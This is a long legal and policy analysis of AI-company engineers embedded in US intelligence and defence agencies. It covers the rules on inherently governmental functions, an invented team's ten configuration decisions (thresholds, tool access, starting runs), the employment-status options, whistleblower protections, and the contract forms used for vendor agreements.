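American intelligence agencies, including the NSA, have a separate rule in Intelligence Community Directive 612 (2009), which bars core contract personnel from inherently governmental activities. Core contract personnel directly support intelligence agencies and typically work beside government staff, doing similar work. The directive takes its definition of inherently governmental activities from Circular A-76, a White House policy on commercial work. The Congressional Research Service found that the circular's basic definition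 arguably does not differ significantly from the FAIR Act's.

The directive allows agencies to use core contract personnel for seven broad reasons. One is unique technical expertise that government employees lack, which would cover an engineer who knows an unreleased model. Others include a temporary surge, a shortage of staff and greater efficiency. An agency could almost always find a reason that applied, so in practice the limit on embedded staff comes from the ban on inherently governmental activities.

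But that ban may not cover every vendor engineer. The definition of core contract personnel excludes employees of companies that supply a product, "such as satellites or other manufactured equipment", or that provide ongoing operational support to such a system as part of its life cycle. A vendor could argue that its model is such a product and that its engineers provide this kind of support.

It is reasonable to classify an engineer who installs updates and traces faults as product support. The case is much weaker for one who sits with analysts, builds tools for their mission and helps them interpret results, because that person works like a member of staff. The classification also affects oversight, since the directive requires each agency to report on its core contract personnel every year. If an agency treats all its embedded engineers as product support, its report may leave them out.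 An inspector should ask how the agency classified them and check whether the directive has changed since 2009.

### What the rewrite of the procurement rules changed

In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation. Agencies first adopted interim texts, called class deviations, which replace parts of the regulation until a formal rule is ready. The interim Part 7 kept the ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions, the list of examples and the entry on intelligence operations. It also kept a requirement, useful to investigators, that the contracting officer receive with the statement of work a written determination that none of the functions is inherently governmental. The determination should emphasise how far the circumstances restrict the discretion, responsibility or accountability of officials who use the contractor's work.

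The interim Part 37, published as *FAR Overhaul*, requires special oversight of contracts that support inherently governmental functions or may come close to them, including contracts for recommendations and analyses that can influence government decisions. After awarding a contract, the agency must assign enough qualified employees to watch for contractor encroachment on those functions. Contractors must generally identify themselves as contractors where their status might be unclear, and their documents must be labeled as contractor work or disclose their involvement.

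On 23 June 2026 the government proposed to make the changes permanent. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), one of 12 planned proposed rules, would move the policy on inherently governmental functions from Part 7 to Part 37. The council said its revisions to Part 37 make no substantive change to policy. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* also concludes that the rule keeps the existing standard.

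The law firm Wiley reported in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) that virtually all federal agencies had adopted the interim texts. Comments on the proposal closed on 23 July, and many observers expected final rules to take effect before the end of the year. An official should check whether the final rule on this subject is in effect. Wiley also notes in *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* that a company may hold contracts under the original FAR, the interim text and eventually the final rule. An inspector who quotes the wrong version gives the agency an easy reason to dismiss the finding. For defence contracts, the Department of Defense's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* lists the department's interim versions.

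Another proposed rule could weaken the text later. Under the provision Schwabe describes, FAR sections not required by statute would expire after four years unless the council renewed them. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* puts the period at five years. By both accounts, the sections would stay in the regulation until the council removed them through rulemaking. The FAIR Act definition is statutory and would survive, but some of the supervision duties may lack that protection.

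The rewrite of the FAR does not settle whether Policy Letter 11-01 is still in force, because the letter is a separate document. An official should confirm its status with the procurement policy office or agency counsel before relying on it. If the office has withdrawn it, the definition, the ban, the intelligence entry and the written determination remain, but the official would lose the explicit entry on combat, the two tests in the form described above and the letter's detailed guidance on critical functions. Those parts help most with AI systems, so an agency could sensibly write them into its own procedures or contracts even if the letter is still in force.

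### Agreements outside the procurement rules

The Department of Defense can also use other transaction agreements, which are flexible and fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. The FAR ban applies to contracts for services. When the Office of Federal Procurement Policy explained whom its letter covered, in answer to a question about tribal organisations, it referred to companies working "under a Federal procurement contract". It did not discuss other transactions, but on that wording the letter does not automatically cover them.

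Even under such an agreement, a company could not take command of an intelligence operation, because the laws and orders that give officials that authority still apply. But the procedural requirements for a written determination, a checklist and qualified overseers may no longer apply. The agency and the company can restore these requirements by writing them into the agreement. An overseer should find out which kind of agreement exists before accusing anyone of breaking the FAR.

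An ordinary contract can leave a similar gap. The interim Part 37 defines a service contract as one whose primary purpose is to perform a task rather than supply an item. If an agency buys access to a model and the price includes two engineers, the company might argue that the contract is for a product. That would be a poor reason to exempt engineers who work inside the agency all year from the service contract rules, but the statement of work should settle the point before a dispute arises.

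### Classifying the ten decisions

The table below applies these rules to the invented signals-intelligence team and its ten decisions. It separates the work the vendor's engineers may do from the decision a government official has to make. Agency counsel could reasonably disagree about some entries.

| Decision | What embedded staff may do | What an official must decide | Category of the staff's work |
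|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Propose examples and run the training | Which records to release, and for what purpose | Closely associated and critical |
| Customised model | Run tests and report the results | Whether to accept the model | Closely associated and critical |
| Standing instructions | Draft and edit the text | Any wording that sets agency policy | Closely associated |
| Refusal and classifier thresholds | Adjust them within a written range | The range and the kinds of request to allow | Closely associated and critical |
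| Tools and network access | Build connections and recommend permissions | Who and what gets access, and any action outside the agency | Ordinary technical work, or closely associated when recommending |
| Tasks and targets | Advise on what the model can do | The task or target | Closely associated |
| Starting a run | Start tests and carry out specific orders | Whether to begin an operation against a live target | Ordinary technical work for tests; closely associated for operations |
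| Interpreting output | Explain how the model tends to fail | What the agency concludes | Closely associated |
| Reading logs | Trace faults within approved access | Who may read the logs, and whether the vendor performed well | Usually ordinary technical work |
| Updates, suspension and restoration | Prepare and install versions | Whether to accept a version, and when operations stop or resume | Critical |

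Some of these tasks are easy to classify because the official lists cover them. Accepting or rejecting a contractor's products is on both lists, so only an official can accept the customised model or a new version of it. An agency using a cloud service may have agreed to routine updates when it signed the contract, in which case that agreement is the decision to examine. Choosing targets is part of directing an intelligence operation, so it is also reserved for officials.

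The policy letter treats some work with sensitive information as closely associated with inherently governmental functions, but it excludes situations that the government's industrial security programme already covers, which makes it less of a problem for a vendor to read logs. However, if the vendor uses the logs to argue that its own service met the contract, it is supplying evidence for a judgement that only an official may make.

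Refusal thresholds are harder because the company and the agency both have a legitimate say. A company that will not let its model help with certain requests is setting terms for its own product, not using government authority, even if the agency dislikes the result. This changes when the agency asks for looser safeguards and leaves the safeguards engineer to choose which requests to allow. If analysts use the model to decide whose phone to monitor, the engineer is then setting part of the agency's surveillance policy, which can affect private people's liberty.

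The discretion test helps distinguish carrying out an agency's decision from making one for it. Suppose the mission manager has approved a list of request types and a threshold range of 0.6 to 0.7, and reviews a sample of the newly allowed requests every week. An engineer who moves the threshold from 0.62 to 0.66 is carrying out the manager's decision. If there is no approved list or range, an engineer who raises the threshold to 0.9 because analysts complained has made the decision for the agency, even if the manager signs a monthly summary.

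In the invented team, the network security officer approves the model's access to tools, which is sensible when a tool only reads the agency's own files. But if a tool lets the model send commands to foreign telephone networks, a standing permission lets the model act there without further approval, and a network security officer may have no authority to approve an intrusion. Whoever can authorise the operation should also approve that access. An investigator who finds a government signature on the form still has to check what the signatory had the power to approve.

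Whether a contractor's engineer may start a run depends on what the model will do. The engineer can start a test on a copy of a router's software without deciding anything for the government. The engineer can also start a run that summarises intercepts the agency has already collected, if it follows standing orders. Starting a run against a live foreign network is part of directing an intelligence operation, so an official has to make that decision. The engineer could still type the command, as long as an officer has named the network, the permitted steps and the stopping point, and that officer can halt the run at any time.

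It is more doubtful whether a contractor may steer the run. The model might unexpectedly reach a hospital's systems, leaving the engineer a few seconds to decide whether it should continue. The officer's order did not cover the hospital, and the officer may not be able to follow events quickly enough to intervene. A government operator should make choices like this. In the invented team, nobody approves runs, so an engineer who starts one against a foreign network on a night shift is performing an inherently governmental function.

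### When approval is only formal

A critic could accept every entry in the table but object that it shows only who has authority on paper. On this view, engineers make the important choices during configuration, when they select the examples, thresholds and tests. The mission manager then receives a proposal with only one option left and approves it.

A counterargument is that officials have always relied on outside experts and the law allows it. The FAIR Act normally excludes advice from its definition of inherently governmental functions. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy also rejected requests to reserve all work closely associated with those functions for federal employees, because agencies would lose expertise they need. It pointed to federally funded research centres, which do engineering and analysis integral to an agency's mission. A contractor's use of discretion does not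 by itself make a task inherently governmental.

Both positions have support in the policy letter, and which one applies depends on whether the official could have decided otherwise. The office warned that an official's review must not be a "rubber stamp", which it described as a review in which the official depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot evaluate a draft independently or consider alternatives. The warning concerned memoranda on contract prices, but the office applied the same principle to other documents that contractors prepare for an official's approval.

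By that standard, the objection succeeds for the four decisions that the invented team's mission manager signs but cannot explain. Describing the engineers' work as advice does not change this if nobody in the agency can evaluate it. The objection fails for the standing instructions, because the senior analyst can read the draft, dispute it and write a different one.

To meet the letter's standard, the agency needs enough employees who can make independent and informed evaluations. Officials do not have to understand every parameter of a model, and the mission manager can rely on a colleague with the right training. That colleague has to work for the government, because a review by a second engineer from the same vendor would not be independent.

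An investigator can look for evidence that the official who signed off on a vendor's proposal made a real decision. This includes whether the official saw more than one option, whether anyone outside the vendor tested the change, how long the official had, and whether the official has ever rejected or altered a proposal. A year without a rejection may only mean that the proposals were good. But if the file also contains no alternatives and no government test, the signature is weak evidence that the agency decided anything.

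Real review takes time, which is a serious problem for a team that builds several applications a day, as US Transportation Command's did. The discretion test partly solves this, because officials can set limits in advance instead of approving each change. An engineer could then freely change a summary's layout but would need approval to change which sources it leaves out. Advance limits work badly for further training, because it can change a model's behavior on subjects that nobody thought to restrict.

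### A fixed ban as the alternative

Congress can avoid many of these arguments by naming a job that contractors may not do. In 2009, five years after the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison became public, it limited the use of contractors to interrogate detainees. Under such a rule, an inspector can begin by asking who carried out the interrogation and who employed them. The outcome would still depend on the current statute's definitions and any exceptions, but the inspector would not have to work out how much discretion the interrogator had.

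Congress has reserved other work in this way without following a single principle. The Congressional Research Service found statutes that declare both an agency's strategic planning and work running hydroelectric plants at Army Corps of Engineers projects inherently governmental. Congress has also blocked outsourcing by barring agencies from spending money on it. The absence of AI configuration from such statutes is therefore not evidence that it is less important than the work they cover.

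The procurement policy office had a chance to adopt firmer limits in 2011. About 30,000 people sent it a form letter asking it to classify all closely associated and critical functions, all intelligence activities, and training for interrogation as inherently governmental. About 240 people sent a different form letter warning that the policy would discourage managers from making full use of the private sector. The office added combat and some security work to its list of inherently governmental functions but kept the flexible tests for most other work.

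Those tests can adapt to new tools and let an agency use skills it does not have. But the agency judges its own arrangement, at least at first, and needs skilled employees to do that honestly. Two offices could reach different conclusions about the same engineer. Outsiders may never see the reasoning, and they cannot use the policy letter to challenge it in court.

A fixed ban is easier to check and harder for an agency under pressure to explain away, but its drafters have to anticipate how people will do the work. Suppose Congress barred contractors from operating AI models in offensive cyber operations. The ban would clearly cover an engineer who started a run against a foreign network, but it might not cover one who changed the model's thresholds the day before, or one who dictated commands for an officer to type. Broader wording could cover both cases but might also stop an engineer from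 repairing a fault that no government employee knows how to fix.

Congress could combine the two approaches. A short statute could require a government employee to choose every target and order every run against a live foreign system, and leave configuration to the existing tests. The engineer on the night shift would then clearly be violating the statute, but someone would still have to examine the safeguards engineer's changes one by one.

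## Choosing the employment status of the staff

The ban on contracting out government decisions applies to contractors, so an agency could avoid part of it by giving the engineer a different status. It could appoint the engineer as a temporary expert, borrow them from the company, commission them as a reserve officer or hire them permanently. Most of these options give the government more authority over the engineer than a contract does. They also subject the engineer to ethics laws that can prevent them from working on their own company's model, which is usually the work the agency wanted them to do.

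The table compares five ways to bring in the same person, such as the invented team's safeguards engineer. An agency's own rules can add further limits.

| Status | Who gives orders | Who pays | Ethics and conflict-of-interest laws | Inherently governmental work | Who can discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor employee | Vendor's managers, within the tasks the contract sets | Vendor, from the contract price | Mainly contract terms and company policy | No | Vendor; the agency can withdraw access |
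| Temporary expert | Agency | Agency, or the vendor if the expert waives government pay | Federal conflict laws, some in a lighter form for short service | Limited: no final policy decisions and no supervising employees | Agency, mainly by ending the appointment |
| Talent-exchange participant | Agency, under a three-way agreement | Vendor, which cannot bill the government for it | Most federal conflict laws, but no limits after leaving | No | Vendor; the agency can end the assignment |
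| Reserve officer | Military superiors, while on duty | The armed service for military duty, the company for the civilian job | Federal conflict laws, lighter or full depending on the duty | Yes, within assigned duties | The armed service, under military law while on duty |
| Permanent employee | Agency | Agency | All federal conflict laws | Yes | Agency |

### Why vendor staff usually come as contractors

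The most important difference for an embedded engineer is that federal employees are subject to section 208 of title 18, the main criminal law on conflicts of interest. It bars them from taking a substantial part in a specific matter, such as a contract, that would affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. An engineer who joined the NSA as a federal employee while keeping a job at Anthropic could not advise the agency to renew its Mythos contract. They might not be able to customise Mythos either, unless the agency granted a waiver.

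LawAI, a legal research institute, notes in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that conflict-of-interest restrictions do not apply to contractors in the same way as to federal employees. A vendor's engineer can therefore work all day on the vendor's product, recommend that the agency buy more of it and own shares in the vendor.

Contractor status is the most practical choice, but it has the weakest personal ethics rules. The agency can refuse an engineer entry or ask for a replacement, but it cannot reprimand them or cut their pay. It must also rely on the contract to require disclosures that the law would require of a federal employee in a similar job.

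### Temporary experts and the nonprofit rule

Federal agencies can appoint outside experts and consultants for short periods, regardless of who usually employs them. According to LawAI, these appointees may lead a project but may not supervise federal employees, make final decisions on policy, fill in during staff shortages or do work that the agency's regular employees already do. The last two limits mean that an agency can't use these appointments simply because it has too few engineers.

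The government can pay an expert at most the base rate for the top step of its general pay scale, about $163,000 a year in 2025. OpenAI advertises up to $280,000 plus equity for its government engineers. An expert can waive the government's pay and keep drawing a salary from the vendor. The appointment is then almost free for the agency, but the expert works under its orders while the vendor pays for all of their time.

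Some experts are also special government employees, a category in ethics law rather than a way of hiring someone. The U.S. Code's *§ 202. Definitions* applies it to people whom the government engages for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. Some conflict rules are lighter for them, but section 208 still applies. The category suits an engineer who comes in for a few weeks after an incident, but not one who works at the agency full time for a year.

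An agency in a hurry could use Schedule A, a group of powers to hire without the usual competition for government jobs. The power for a "critical hiring need" allows a wider range of work, but the appointment lasts 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, and the government must pay the salary.

The terms of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act look more suitable, but the act excludes for-profit companies. It lets an agency borrow someone for up to two years, with one extension of up to two more, and negotiate with the lending institution over how to split the cost. The lender must be a government, a university, a federally funded research centre or another organisation that is legally a nonprofit. Organisations in the last group must show the agency a statement of their nonprofit status from the tax authorities. LawAI notes that the exclusion extends to public benefit corporations, which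 are for-profit companies with a stated social purpose. It was unsure whether OpenAI, which has both nonprofit and for-profit parts, would qualify, because the answer could depend on which part employed the engineer.

LawAI suggests that Congress consider opening the act to companies that employ AI security specialists, with safeguards against undue influence. This would give agencies access to the people who know the models best, but the company lending an employee would often be selling its model to the agency. The present rule has one advantage for oversight, which is that an agency can use the act to borrow someone from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that person could test a vendor's customised model without working for the vendor.

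### What the talent-exchange statute forbids

The Department of Defense has its own program for borrowing company staff, the Public-Private Talent Exchange. PolicyRisk's *§1599g Public-private Talent Exchange* reproduces the statute as it stood in April 2026. The department, the company and the employee sign an agreement, and the company continues to pay the employee. An assignment lasts between three months and two years and can be renewed up to a total of four years. Either the department or the company may end it at any time for any reason.

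The Department of Defense's *Information Paper* (2025) allows directors of defence agencies with their own hiring authority to approve exchanges. The NSA's director may be one of them, but intelligence agencies also have a separate exchange programme, so counsel should check which statute covers each assignment.

For a company employee working inside the department, section 1599g forbids:

- doing inherently governmental work
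- having access to trade secrets or other nonpublic information that is of commercial value to the company that sent them
- using the assignment to get around limits on the size of the department's workforce.

The company may not charge the employee's pay or benefits to any federal contract.

Until 2021, the first ban had an exception that let an exchange participant do inherently governmental work if the defence secretary asked for it in writing, but Congress removed that exception. An exchange participant is therefore an unusual kind of insider, whom many ethics laws treat as a federal employee but who may not make a federal employee's decisions.

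The ban on access to commercially valuable information is the hardest to reconcile with embedded AI work. Logs of how analysts use a model, lists of its failures and plans for future purchases would all help the company that makes it. The statute covers any nonpublic information of commercial value to the employer, although PolicyRisk's plain-language summary describes the ban as covering the employer's own trade secrets. The ban could therefore also keep an Anthropic engineer from testing a rival's model, since the results would have commercial value to Anthropic.

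Section 208 also applies to exchange participants. A vendor's engineer on an exchange could more safely teach officials how to test models in general, or help the department hire technical staff, than customise the vendor's own product. If an agency says its embedded engineers are on an exchange, an inspector should ask how they do their work without seeing information their employer would want.

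The defence act for fiscal year 2026 exempted exchange participants from section 207 of title 18, which restricts what people may do after leaving government. The Department of War's *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the example of a contractor's engineer who spends a year at the department. Under the old rule, the engineer could not contact their former office there for one to two years after returning to the company. Now they can contact it immediately about projects and technical matters.

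The department argues that the old restriction discouraged the best people from taking part, which is plausible for an engineer whose job is to work with the military. The change also removes the legal delay before the engineer can use those military contacts for the company. Laws on bribery, disclosing confidential information and procurement still apply during the assignment.

### Detachment 201

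In June 2025 the U.S. Army began commissioning technology executives as part-time reserve officers. The Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes their unit as a group of senior advisers who work on targeted projects. The first four became lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. Three more executives joined in June 2026.

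These officers do much less hands-on work than embedded engineers. According to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*, they must serve at least 112 hours a year, or about 14 working days, and can do some of this remotely. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports that the first group advised on munitions supply chains, autonomous systems and defences against drones. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said they also helped develop the placement of software developers in operational units.

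The first group's ethics rules caused immediate concern. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (Military.com, 2025) found that the executives would not withdraw from their companies' business with the Pentagon. Military.com spoke to nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides, who broadly supported bringing technical talent into uniform, but nearly all criticised how the Army had done it. MeriTalk reported that the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general on 1 July 2025 to investigate.

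A year later an Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that recusal from any matter affecting the officers' financial interests was "mandatory". The officers also file confidential financial disclosures and may not take part in choosing vendors, and lawyers review each of their tasks. This and the earlier account can both be true, because an executive can stay out of Palantir's affairs while in uniform and still help Palantir win Army contracts the rest of the year. The Army's rules control what the officers do for the Army but do much less about what they learn there or whom they meet.

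The rules also limit what the officers can contribute. Miller said that Sankar, the technology chief of one of the Army's largest AI suppliers, could not deal with any AI programme in his reserve role but had been very helpful on managing talent. This restriction may be the right way to handle his conflict of interest, but it would not work for an engineer whose only task is to adapt a particular model.

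The ethics laws that apply to a reserve officer depend on the type and length of duty. An officer on active duty solely for training counts as a special government employee. An officer who volunteers for more than 130 days of extended active duty comes under the same conflict-of-interest rules as a regular officer. *U.S. v. Baird* (1994), a summary by the Office of Government Ethics, describes an appeals court ruling that applied these stricter rules to a reservist who had passed the 130-day limit.

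However, the number of days served does not always decide the status. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *General Reserve Matrix* gives the example of a reserve officer with three sets of 90-day orders in a year. That officer would still be a special government employee, because the military decides the status before each period of duty begins. An inspector should therefore ask for the orders as well as the total days served. Section 208 applies under either set of rules.

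### The case for hiring engineers permanently

Permanent employees of the agency avoid most of these difficulties because they answer only to the agency, are allowed to make decisions for the government, and have no job at the vendor to protect. They can also compare one company's model with another's and stay at the agency when it changes suppliers.

The government has difficulty finding enough technologists. Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reported in May that Tech Force, the recruitment programme for early-career technologists, had brought in only 10 of its planned 1,000 people. The programme followed a year of government downsizing that removed almost 20,000 technology workers.

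Recruitment then sped up. According to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), about 60 people had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, half the original goal. That is still one new engineer for every 40 technology workers who left. The total covers the whole government and does not show how many recruits have security clearances or could customise a frontier model.

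Slow procedures are part of the reason. FedScoop reports that the Department of Energy's chief information officer complained of lengthy onboarding even after Tech Force had found the candidates. Security clearances for intelligence work add to the wait. LawAI estimates that a top secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence can take six months to more than a year. In that time, a vendor may replace the model the recruit was supposed to work on.

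Keeping people is another problem, since Tech Force recruits serve for two years. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the programme, has announced that partner companies will nominate employees for temporary government service and help former recruits move into private-sector jobs. The programme may therefore train some of the engineers vendors later embed in agencies.

In November, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reported on a House bill to make it easier for such recruits to stay. Retention in an older programme suggests that many would accept. *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (Kuang, 2026) reports that 87% of 71 graduating fellows were continuing in full-time government jobs. That rate is good, but it amounts to about 62 people across the whole government.

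An agency may also already employ people who could help. Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues (2021), in *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, interviewed 31 experts and analysed personnel data, and concluded that the Pentagon employed more AI talent than its leaders realised. They counted anyone who helped to design, test, buy or maintain AI systems, so their finding does not show that many of these people could retrain a large language model. It also predates the recent departures. But a statistician or a software tester could learn to check a vendor's work much sooner than to do all of it.

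This makes limited insourcing more realistic than replacing the vendor's staff. In the invented agency, two or three permanent employees would help the mission manager judge the four decisions that only the vendor now understands, by running independent tests and questioning the vendor's proposals. They could not keep the system running if the vendor withdrew, so the agency would still need a plan for that.

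### Divided loyalty and the way back to industry

An embedded engineer can be honest and still favour their employer. Suppose analysts ask whether a model's mistakes are serious enough to justify switching to a competitor. The engineer knows the model well, may believe that the next version will fix the problem, and will benefit if the agency waits. Disclosing shares and outside income reveals the financial interest but does not give the agency a second opinion.

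Loyalty can also shift toward the agency. After a year in a command, an engineer may identify with its officers and start to treat the company's safeguards as obstacles. OpenAI counts its cleared staff among its protections against misuse, so this would weaken one of its own controls. Rotating staff would reduce the risk but would also remove people who understand the mission.

Similar questions arise when much more senior people move between agencies and vendors. Dan Driscoll, as Army secretary, swore in the second group of Detachment 201 officers in June 2026. He left the Pentagon in September, and two months later OpenAI hired him as senior counsellor for national security modernisation. According to *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026), he will advise the company's public and private partners on policy and strategy. Paul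 Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Fortune that OpenAI was hiring senior officials to strengthen its relationship with the government and its business with agencies. Driscoll said he was joining to help the United States and its allies use the technology responsibly. These motives are compatible, and Rogelberg does not report that Driscoll broke any rule. But while in office, Driscoll had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software rather than commission its own. Such a policy helps companies like OpenAI whether or not the official who adopts it later works for one.

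Section 207 generally bars former senior officials, for a year after they leave, from contacting their old department to influence it on someone else's behalf. It does not stop them from privately advising a new employer on how the department works. An engineer returning from a talent exchange no longer faces even that limit on contact. A contractor's engineer never faced it, because they were never a government employee. The strictest limits therefore apply to people who formally leave government, while those who move most often between government and companies may face none.

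A former Army secretary can be as dangerous as the engineers, and knows far more about budgets and the people who control them. But an engineer may know more specific things, such as which model failed an agency's test and what the agency plans to buy instead. An agency that wants a cooling-off period for the engineers has to put it in the contract or the exchange agreement.

### Objecting to the work

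In the week the Pentagon announced its May 2026 agreements, hundreds of Google employees urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified work. According to the Miami Herald's *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*, they wanted to prevent "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses, which they warned might occur without their knowledge because the work is classified.

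The employees were right that secrecy weakens their ability to object. Staff at a company's headquarters can oppose a type of contract, but they cannot check how an agency uses the model. An embedded engineer might see the kind of use the letter describes and be unable to tell anyone who signed it.

An engineer's options when given an objectionable task depend on their employment status. A contractor's engineer can refuse and ask their employer for different work. The agency cannot punish the refusal directly, but the employer can dismiss the engineer unless the law or an employment contract protects them. A reserve officer on duty must obey lawful orders, and an order is not unlawful just because it breaches a company's usage policy. Civil servants must also follow lawful instructions, although federal law gives most of them some protection if they refuse to break the law.

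An engineer who objects to a task only because it violates the vendor's policy is usually in a stronger position as a contractor than as an officer, because the company can support the refusal as a matter of contract. If the company prefers to keep the customer happy, the engineer has few other ways to resist.

### Protected channels and their gaps

Reporting wrongdoing, unlike refusing to take part in it, may involve disclosing secrets. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives employees and contractors of intelligence agencies a lawful way to bring an "urgent concern" to Congress. The person takes the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass a credible complaint to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the person can still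 approach the committees after telling the inspector general and getting instructions on how to do so securely.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 created a channel for reporting concerns to Congress but did little to protect the people who used it. Since 2018, section 3234 of title 50 of the U.S. Code has prohibited reprisals against contractor employees at intelligence agencies for lawful disclosures to recipients such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees. A separate provision bars agencies from revoking a security clearance in retaliation. Congress has amended these laws several times, so a company lawyer should check the current wording before advising an engineer.

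Several gaps matter for AI staff:

- The subject may not qualify. An urgent concern does not include a difference of opinion about public policy. If an agency uses a model in a way that is lawful but violates the vendor's policy, the engineer may have no protected complaint to make.
- Enforcement stays mostly inside the executive branch. Section 3234 leaves it to the President and does not give the engineer an ordinary right to sue.
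- Retaliation can be hard to prove. An agency can tell the vendor that it no longer needs a particular engineer, and the vendor can move them to another project without mentioning the complaint.
- Protection varies with the workplace. Section 4701 of title 10 protects defence contractor employees and eventually lets them go to court, but it excludes disclosures connected with intelligence agencies. The same engineer could therefore have stronger rights at a combatant command than at the NSA.

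Talent-exchange participants may lack whistleblower protection. Section 1599g treats them as federal employees only for the laws it lists, and the list does not include chapter 23 of title 5, which contains the main whistleblower protections for civil servants. They may not be covered as contractors either, since the company sends them under an exchange agreement. A lawyer should settle this before the assignment begins. A separate military law protects reserve officers who report to members of Congress, inspectors general or their chain of command.

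None of these channels covers a general public statement of concern, even by a permanent employee. FedScoop reports that Pete Waterman, who directs a federal programme for approving cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn in August that veterans' preference had made it hard to hire for Tech Force. The government temporarily put him on administrative leave. His post was about recruitment, whereas an engineer who published classified details could face prosecution.

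### What cleared staff may tell their employer

An engineer with a security clearance can share classified information only with colleagues at the vendor who are also cleared and need it for authorised work. For some intelligence programmes, those colleagues must also have specific access. These rules may prevent the engineer from telling even the vendor's chief executive about the work.

The engineer can usually tell a manager that they object to an assignment, want to leave it or have had a dispute about their duties, as long as the explanation reveals nothing classified. They can report a software fault if the description does not disclose the target, the data or the purpose. The engineer should check with the agency's security office or a cleared lawyer before sending the report, because a technical detail that seems harmless can reveal an operation to someone who already knows part of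 it.

This limits the vendor's ability to enforce its own rules. OpenAI has said it could end its contract if the government broke the terms. But if the only person who saw the breach was an engineer in a classified facility, the executives who would make that decision might never learn of it. The vendor needs someone with the right clearance and access who can receive the engineer's report and act on it. A vendor that cannot name that person should not count its embedded staff as a safeguard against the agency.

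The vendor also cannot require engineers to bring every concern to the company first. An engineer who suspects a crime by both the agency and their own manager needs a way to report it that bypasses both. Before the work starts, each engineer should know how to contact the agency's inspector general and a cleared lawyer who represents the engineer rather than the company.

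## Writing the agreement with the AI company

Most embedded engineers are contractors, so the laws for disciplining federal employees largely do not apply to them. Their duties to the agency have to come from the agreement their employer signs. The agreement's legal form affects how much it can achieve, because it determines who may change the work, examine the records, contest a decision or end the arrangement.

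### Three forms of agreement

Under an ordinary federal contract, the government has powers that a commercial customer lacks. It can end the contract for its convenience, even if the company has done nothing wrong, and it can often order changes without the company's consent. But the standard terms for commercial products have traditionally required both sides to agree to a change, so an official should check which terms the contract uses.

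The company has much less freedom to stop. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that a contractor in a dispute must typically keep working and seek a remedy afterwards, usually money. Getting one can take months or years. Trope adds in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that a contractor that stopped work would probably be in material breach. Stopping would also damage its performance record, which officials update at least once a year and consult before awarding new contracts.

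Google faced this problem with Project Maven, in which it trained software to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees asked the company to cancel the contract. Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel it, although the contract is not public. Management kept the project going and later decided not to seek follow-on work.

An other transaction agreement has few of these defaults. It falls outside the Contract Disputes Act, which sets the process for disputes over ordinary contracts, so the parties have only the dispute procedures, termination rights and remedies they negotiate. Depending on how carefully it is drafted, the agreement could let either side suspend work within an hour or might provide no remedy at all. Federal law gives Congress's auditors access to records under some larger agreements of this kind, but counsel should confirm the current threshold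 and exceptions.

OpenAI did not say what form its Pentagon deal takes, but it is probably an other transaction agreement. The February 2026 text that The Intercept obtained amends a July 2025 agreement, and Tillipman identifies Anthropic's July 2025 award from the same office as an other transaction agreement. If OpenAI's is one too, the public cannot assume that any standard protection applies to its embedded engineers.

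When an agency gets a model through an integrator, the developer may have no contract with the agency for that use. The developer's rights come instead from a commercial agreement with the integrator. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks this way, and it was the platform companies that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for defence work.

A developer that cannot see how an agency uses its model may have to ask the integrator, and in one case the government treated such a question as evidence of a threat. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon's Emil Michael cited the exchange as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic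 suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Pentagon the company had no objection to the use of its technology in the operation.

| Form | Who can order changes | Who can audit | How disputes run | Who can terminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federal contract | Contracting officer, or both sides together under commercial terms | Government auditors, mainly on costs and payments | Company keeps working and claims money, over months or years | Government, at short notice; company has little right to stop |
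| Other transaction agreement | Whoever the agreement names | Whoever the agreement names, plus Congress's auditors in some larger deals | By whatever process and deadline the parties chose | Either side, if the agreement allows it and as fast as it allows |
| Chain through an integrator | Agency instructs the integrator, which may need the developer's consent | Agency can audit the integrator, but the developer only if the lower contract permits it | Separately at each level, under different terms and timetables | Agency can drop the integrator; developer can cut off the integrator only as their own contract allows |

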